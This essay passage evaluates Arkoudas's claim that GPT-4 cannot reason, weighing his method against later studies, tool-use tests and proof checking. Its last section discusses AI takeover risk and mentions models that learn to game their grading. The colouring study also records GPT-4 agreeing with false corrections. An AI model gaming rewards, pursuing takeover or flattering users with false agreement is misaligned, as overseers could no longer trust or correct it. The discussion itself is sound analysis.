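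Arkoudas's follow-up questions are not independent tests, because GPT-4 bases each new answer on the whole conversation so far, including its own mistakes. Five wrong answers in one conversation are evidence that GPT-4 recovers badly once it has gone wrong. Learning how often it goes wrong in the first place requires starting new conversations.

How Arkoudas chose the 21 problems also affects what they can show. If they were a random sample of elementary reasoning problems, a score of 0 out of 21 would rule out an overall success rate above about 13%. But if he had tried 100 problems and kept the 21 that GPT-4 failed, its success rate would have been 79%. He doesn't say how many he tried. His introduction to the card task contains a hint of selection. He writes that GPT-3.5 had failed an earlier version in January and introduces "another version that GPT-4.0 fails badly", but he doesn't mention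 how GPT-4 did on the January version.

Davis and Marcus (2022) show how much a full tally can add in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. In 2020 they had published a scathing article about the failures of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, but they also ran 157 supplementary tests with about 80 distinct examples. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. A reader who saw only the failures would not have known that GPT-3 succeeded about as often. Davis and Marcus chose their examples too, so the tally is not an estimate of GPT-3's general ability, but it lets readers see what they left out of the article.

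### One flat tyre

Arkoudas expected the charge of cherry-picking and rejects it. He writes that he is not making a statistical claim about a population, and that in some inquiries the whole point is to look for failures, as when people debug a program or search for a countermodel to a supposed theorem. He suggests calling this "lemon-picking". He argues that a car dealer can't excuse a flat tyre by pointing out that the other three are fine. Likewise, a bridge that is 90% likely to stand up is not acceptable, and neither is an online shop that charges the right amount most of the time.

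This defence works against the strong thesis, and the re-runs don't weaken it. If GPT-4 sometimes puts Boston on the left and sometimes on the right, the fault is intermittent. An intermittent fault in a component is arguably worse than a constant one because testing may miss it.

The bridge comparison gives less support to the weak thesis. An average person also gets some elementary problems wrong, so the relevant evidence would be how often GPT-4 and people each fail the same set of problems, which makes the thesis a statistical claim after all.

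The 21 problems give the least support to the claim that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable" of reasoning. Failures can show that GPT-4 reasons unreliably without showing that it never reasons, and a single genuine piece of reasoning would refute the claim. The paper itself contains possible examples. Its abstract grants GPT-4 "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance", and in the Agatha puzzle GPT-4 eliminated Charles by a valid argument. Arkoudas says he would suspect memorisation, which is possible for a puzzle with a published solution. But if he attributed every success to memorisation, no transcript could count against his claim. To distinguish reasoning from memorisation, he would need to test GPT-4 on problems it could not have seen and record its successes as well as its failures.

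### Support on Language Log, and Arkoudas's response

The linguist Mark Liberman took Arkoudas's side in *LLMs can't reason?*, posted on the blog Language Log on 8 August 2023. He wrote that the paper agreed with his own, "much more limited" experiments, and that language models are built to solve very different kinds of problem. He was surprised by how well they pretend to answer questions that are beyond them, a habit he knew from teaching. He particularly valued Arkoudas's distinction between false statements about the world, which a search engine may catch, and faulty logic in an answer to a brand-new problem, where there is nothing to look up. Liberman did not describe his experiments in the post, so it adds an informed opinion but no further test results.

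The commenters were less united. Derin thought existing models can reason, but that their design limits how deeply. He complained that the paper hardly mentions prompting methods that give a model more room to work. Paul Garrett wondered how much human intelligence is mimicry, even in mathematical research. Wanda, a biology teacher, found the free version of ChatGPT about as good at hard problems as her B students, who she suspected were also doing word association. Daniel Barkalow, by contrast, held that people reason unconsciously and use language to examine the result, so a language model that talks like a reasoner is no more a reasoner than one that claims to have played tennis is a tennis player.

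Liberman cited the paper again a few days later in *More on LLMs' current problem-solving abilities* (2023), alongside a benchmark of college-level science on which language models had solved about a third of the problems. The commenter Chester Draws thought most people couldn't do as well, and that the score was too high for the models' ability to be only apparent. AntC asked which third they had solved. A person can decline a question outside their field, but a language model answers everything in the same tone, so the user can't tell which answers are correct.

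Arkoudas took little part in these exchanges. The user owenversteeg wrote to him with a link to the Hacker News discussion, and described the aim as finding out what had gone wrong, not accusing him. Arkoudas does not appear among the replies there. Preprints.org lists one comment by him beside the paper's second version. His caveat that GPT-4 might answer differently on another run was already in the text he submitted on 3 August. The revision of 10 August keeps the caveat but still doesn't give the model version or the number of runs.

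## Did larger studies and later systems bear out the wider claims?

### A hundred graphs instead of one

Arkoudas gave GPT-4 one graph to colour. It failed, and it did not recover when he pointed out its mistakes. In October 2023, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati of Arizona State University ran a similar test on 100 graphs. Their paper, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, cites Arkoudas's paper among the sceptical studies. They generated the graphs at random, with 10 to 17 vertices and 24 edges on average. They told GPT-4 how many colours it could use, and every problem had a solution.

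| What happened after the first answer | Graphs coloured correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| GPT-4 checked its own answers and tried again, for up to 15 rounds | 1 |
| A reliable program checked the answers and GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds | About 40 |
| GPT-4 gave 15 separate answers and a program picked out any correct one | 40 |

Sixteen is a poor score, but it is better than guessing. A random colouring with three colours has a two-in-three chance of getting any one edge right, so it would almost never get all 24 edges right.

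Self-checking made things worse because GPT-4 did not recognise its own correct answers. It produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs. In 39 of those cases, GPT-4 rejected the colouring when checking it, inventing edges between vertices of the same colour, and the conversation moved on to a wrong answer. The remaining colouring was kept only because the rounds had run out. In a separate test, Stechly and colleagues showed 100 correct colourings to GPT-4, and it accepted two.

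Using the reliable program helped, but the content of its feedback made little difference. Telling GPT-4 to "try again" worked about as well as giving it a full list of the errors, and 15 independent attempts did as well as either. In a further test, the program reported errors in edges that were correctly coloured. GPT-4 changed 94% of them, the same rate as for real errors. This supports Arkoudas's reading of his own conversations, in which GPT-4 kept agreeing with him and then making mistakes again. Its agreement was poor evidence that it had understood the correction, since it would probably have agreed with a false one too.

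The experiment has a weakness that Arkoudas's conversation lacks. The prompt told GPT-4 to list the colours and write nothing else, so the 16% is a score for immediate answers. GPT-4 might have done better if it could have worked through the graph in writing first.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate reasoning from memory by changing the rules of familiar tasks. They used a fixed release of GPT-4, gpt-4-0314. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right, so 45 + 38 is 84 instead of 83. To adapt to this, someone has to understand carrying rather than just remember sums.

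The study covers 11 tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five of them when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10: 98% | Base 9: 39% |
| Decide whether premises entail a conclusion | Premises mostly fit common sense: 99% | Premises contradict it: 83% |
| Work out what a short program does | List positions start at 0: 74% | They start at 1: 25% |
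| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal set-up: 88% | Knights and bishops swapped: 54% |
| Give coordinates for objects described by compass direction | Normal axes: 98% | Axes rotated by 180 degrees: 9% |

GPT-4 usually understood the new rule. When asked only for the next number in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, as one would expect if it relied partly on familiar examples. Half the openings in the chess task were legal, so guessing would score about 50%, and GPT-4 scored barely above that under the altered rules.

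The entailment task comes closest to reasoning in Arkoudas's sense, and GPT-4 still got 83% right when the premises were false, which is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of the concept of entailment. Arkoudas could reply that a correct verdict may rest on a bad argument. The study gives him some support, because GPT-4 was more often right when the correct verdict matched its own judgment of whether the conclusion was true. But the premises must also have affected its verdicts, because otherwise its score would have collapsed when they changed.

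Adding 16 worked sums to the prompt also raised base-9 accuracy from 39% to 88%, still short of the near-perfect score in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in varying proportions. They suspect that people given enough time could handle the altered rules, but they tested no people, so the study does not settle Arkoudas's weak thesis.

A later exchange shows how a model that lacks one skill can appear to lack another. Two other groups had tested GPT-4 on analogies in a shuffled alphabet. If the order is x, l, k, w, f, and "x l k" becomes "x l w", then "l k w" should become "l k f". GPT-4 did badly, and the groups inferred that it had succeeded with the ordinary alphabet by imitating its training data. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, suspected that GPT-4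 had trouble counting positions in the list. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the problems. A newer variant that could write and run code, which it used only to convert letters into positions, did about as well as the human participants. When told not to use code, it scored only 22.5%.

The reply is persuasive about analogies, and its explanation also fits Arkoudas's row of negation signs. It does not fit the Agatha puzzle or the five blocks, where counting was not the difficulty. Webb and colleagues themselves do not rule out that language models rely on something like retrieval in logical reasoning.

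### Can a system that reasons badly use tools well?

Arkoudas anticipated the proposal that GPT-4 could use a calculator if it cannot multiply, and he called it circular. To use outside programs, a language model has to break the problem into parts, choose a program for each part, translate the part into a form the program accepts and combine the results. This is planning, which requires reasoning. Planning is also computationally very hard, even with a fixed set of well-described tools, and undecidable under more realistic assumptions. He thought it naive to expect language models, as people then understood them, to plan "with any degree of success".

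The appeal to computational hardness proves too much, since hardness concerns only the worst case, as Arkoudas had already conceded about reasoning in general. The circularity is also only partial, because handing over a problem can take less reasoning than solving it. A person who cannot multiply four-digit numbers in their head can easily recognise a multiplication and reach for a calculator. In Webb's experiment, GPT-4 wrote the counting code without being told to.

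Tests from the summer of 2023 nevertheless support part of his worry. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson wrote 105 problems in science and mathematics. Davis had earlier helped compile the tally of GPT-3's successes and failures, and Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who was then on leave at OpenAI. They tested GPT-4 on the problems with each of two tools: Wolfram Alpha, which does mathematics and looks up scientific data, and Code Interpreter, which runs programs that GPT-4 writes.

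They judged GPT-4 with either tool to be much stronger than GPT-4 alone, although they had run few tests without tools. But GPT-4 often used the tools badly. It called Wolfram Alpha 40 times and failed to find the date of the Hundred Years' War, which it could give without the tool. In another problem, Wolfram Alpha returned a probability as an exact fraction with more than 1,500 digits in the numerator and denominator, and GPT-4 neither estimated its value nor requested a decimal. On a compound interest problem, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter did the repeated calculation without running any code and got it wrong.

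*"Calculation-Free" Science Problems* (2023), which contains the transcripts for about half of the test, also shows errors that a calculator could not have prevented. In one problem, Joe and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other, which is possible because the lake is long. GPT-4 treated the lake as a point and answered that they could live at most 20 miles apart. On a related question, it gave the right answer with a seriously wrong explanation, which Arkoudas had feared would happen in tests that mark only the answer.

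Davis and Aaronson warn that their test problems were too few and too haphazard for statistical conclusions. Still, the results suggest a weaker version of the circularity argument, that poor reasoning limits how much a system gains from its tools but does not eliminate the gain.

### The same 105 problems a year later

Nobody seems to have published a systematic re-run of Arkoudas's 21 problems on a system from 2025 or 2026. The Davis and Aaronson problem set offers a better comparison over time. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave it to o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. The table counts only answers that Davis marked entirely right.

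| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 elaborate calculations | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 questions needing no calculation | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| 20 calculations of more general interest | 13 | 12 | 18 |

The totals are 47, 53 and 90 out of 105. The 90, for o1-preview, is slightly generous. Davis describes a wrong sign in its answer about a pendulum and an off-by-one error in its answer about bank accounts, but leaves both problems off the list of failures. Davis also tried only three of the 12 questions about whether three cities lie in clockwise order, and assumed that o1-preview would get the other nine right by the same method. The problems had been online for a year, so o1-preview may have seen them in training, though Davis doubts that this mattered much. None of this could account for the gap between 90 and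 the other two totals.

The questions about cities resemble Arkoudas's problem about Boston. In 2023, GPT-4 got five of the 12 right with Wolfram Alpha and nine with Code Interpreter, while guessing would get six right on average. On the city questions Davis tried, o1-preview looked up each city's latitude and longitude and applied a formula for the signed area of a polygon. It still got other spatial problems wrong. For instance, it failed to account for the moon itself blocking the earth from the view of an astronaut on the far side.

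The o1-preview results show that many of GPT-4's failures did not reflect permanent limits on systems built from language models, though they don't establish what GPT-4 could do in 2023.

### When the test changes

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), a study from Apple, found that adding an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, from 94.9% to 63.0%. Many readers took this as proof that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

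*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test in March with GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic. Apple had not released the problems with irrelevant remarks, so the post used new ones written by a language model. Across all 945 usable problems, the drop was almost the same as before. But many of the remarks were arguably relevant. If a problem about buying something adds that the item was on sale for €12 last month, a careful reader may wonder which price to use. A second language model classified only 117 of the remarks as irrelevant, and on those the drop was between zero and two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

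The August 2024 release of GPT-4o also passed the filtered test, so its result changed because someone examined the questions, not because the system changed. However, a language model chose which remarks to keep, and it may have removed the very ones that mislead language models. A different model kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the drop was still undetectable, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

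Arkoudas's card task has a similar ambiguity, but the graph problem and the Agatha puzzle do not, and re-examining their wording would not make GPT-4's answers correct.

### Generated code

Arkoudas draws three conclusions from his tests. The first is that using language models in software, science or engineering for anything but tedious tasks carries serious risks. He distinguishes coding questions that mainly need knowledge, such as how to unzip a file in Python, from those that need reasoning, such as whether a program gives correct output in every case. He expected language models to help with the first kind, but he also expected faulty code to spread if people relied on them for the second.

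The altered-rules study offers some evidence on both kinds. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write short Python programs, and 87% passed their tests at the first attempt. This fits Arkoudas's view that small, standard components mostly call for knowledge. The researchers then had GPT-4 write in an invented language, identical to Python except that list positions start at 1. On the 53 problems where this difference mattered, the success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. Tests caught those errors, but larger programs rarely have a test for every case, and a reviewer may miss the kind of plausible error that Arkoudas found in GPT-4's proofs.

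### Proof checking

Arkoudas's second conclusion has held up best. He predicted that if language models became better at reasoning, rigorous proof checking would become more important. A model could write its argument in a formal language, and a simple program could check every step. He also suggested training other language models to check arguments in ordinary prose. The graph-colouring results cast doubt on this second method for GPT-4, which rejected nearly every correct answer.

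Writing proofs in a form that software can check suits an unreliable reasoner well. GPT-4's proof about the compiler put a number where the definitions required a stack, and a proof checker would have rejected that line. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same case for AI-written code, arguing that it hardly matters if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from the software verification company Galois, reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed a person to manage the project.

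Cost has been the main obstacle to verifying software. Even experts find such proofs slow and error-prone to write, as the Galois post notes. Kleppmann argues that if language models make the work much cheaper, people can afford to verify far more software.

A proof checker cannot decide whether the theorem covers what its users need. For instance, a proof might guarantee that a program never crashes on inputs up to a certain size, but a person would still have to judge whether that is enough.

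### A takeover by AI

The third conclusion is that scenarios in which a rogue AI subjugates humanity are "exceedingly far-fetched", and that scenarios in which people use AI for sinister ends are also far-fetched, often to the point of absurdity. One of Arkoudas's two arguments for dismissing a rogue AI is that the most advanced system of the day could not tell left from right, so it was premature to design policies against it or its descendants. That argument depended on the state of the technology in 2023, and later systems such as o1-preview have undercut it. Even in 2023 it was a weak argument about descendants, because a system's present failures are little evidence of how fast its successors will improve.

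His other argument is about what a mind is, so better performance cannot refute it. He writes that language models have no desires, because only brains, or things with the same causal powers as brains, can produce mental states. He compares thinking otherwise to expecting a laptop to get wet when it simulates a hurricane.

Even if he is right, the conclusion about takeover does not follow. A chess program has no desires in his sense, yet it reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent. Unlike a simulated hurricane, an agent with access to real accounts and machines can change things outside the computer. A system is dangerous if it pursues harmful ends effectively, whether or not it has feelings about them.

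Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously. One common worry is that models rewarded for high scores in training learn to game the grading. People can have this worry without taking a view about consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, is closer to Arkoudas on the question of minds and argues that today's AI systems are not conscious. He still warns in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, that the technology will be very hard to contain.
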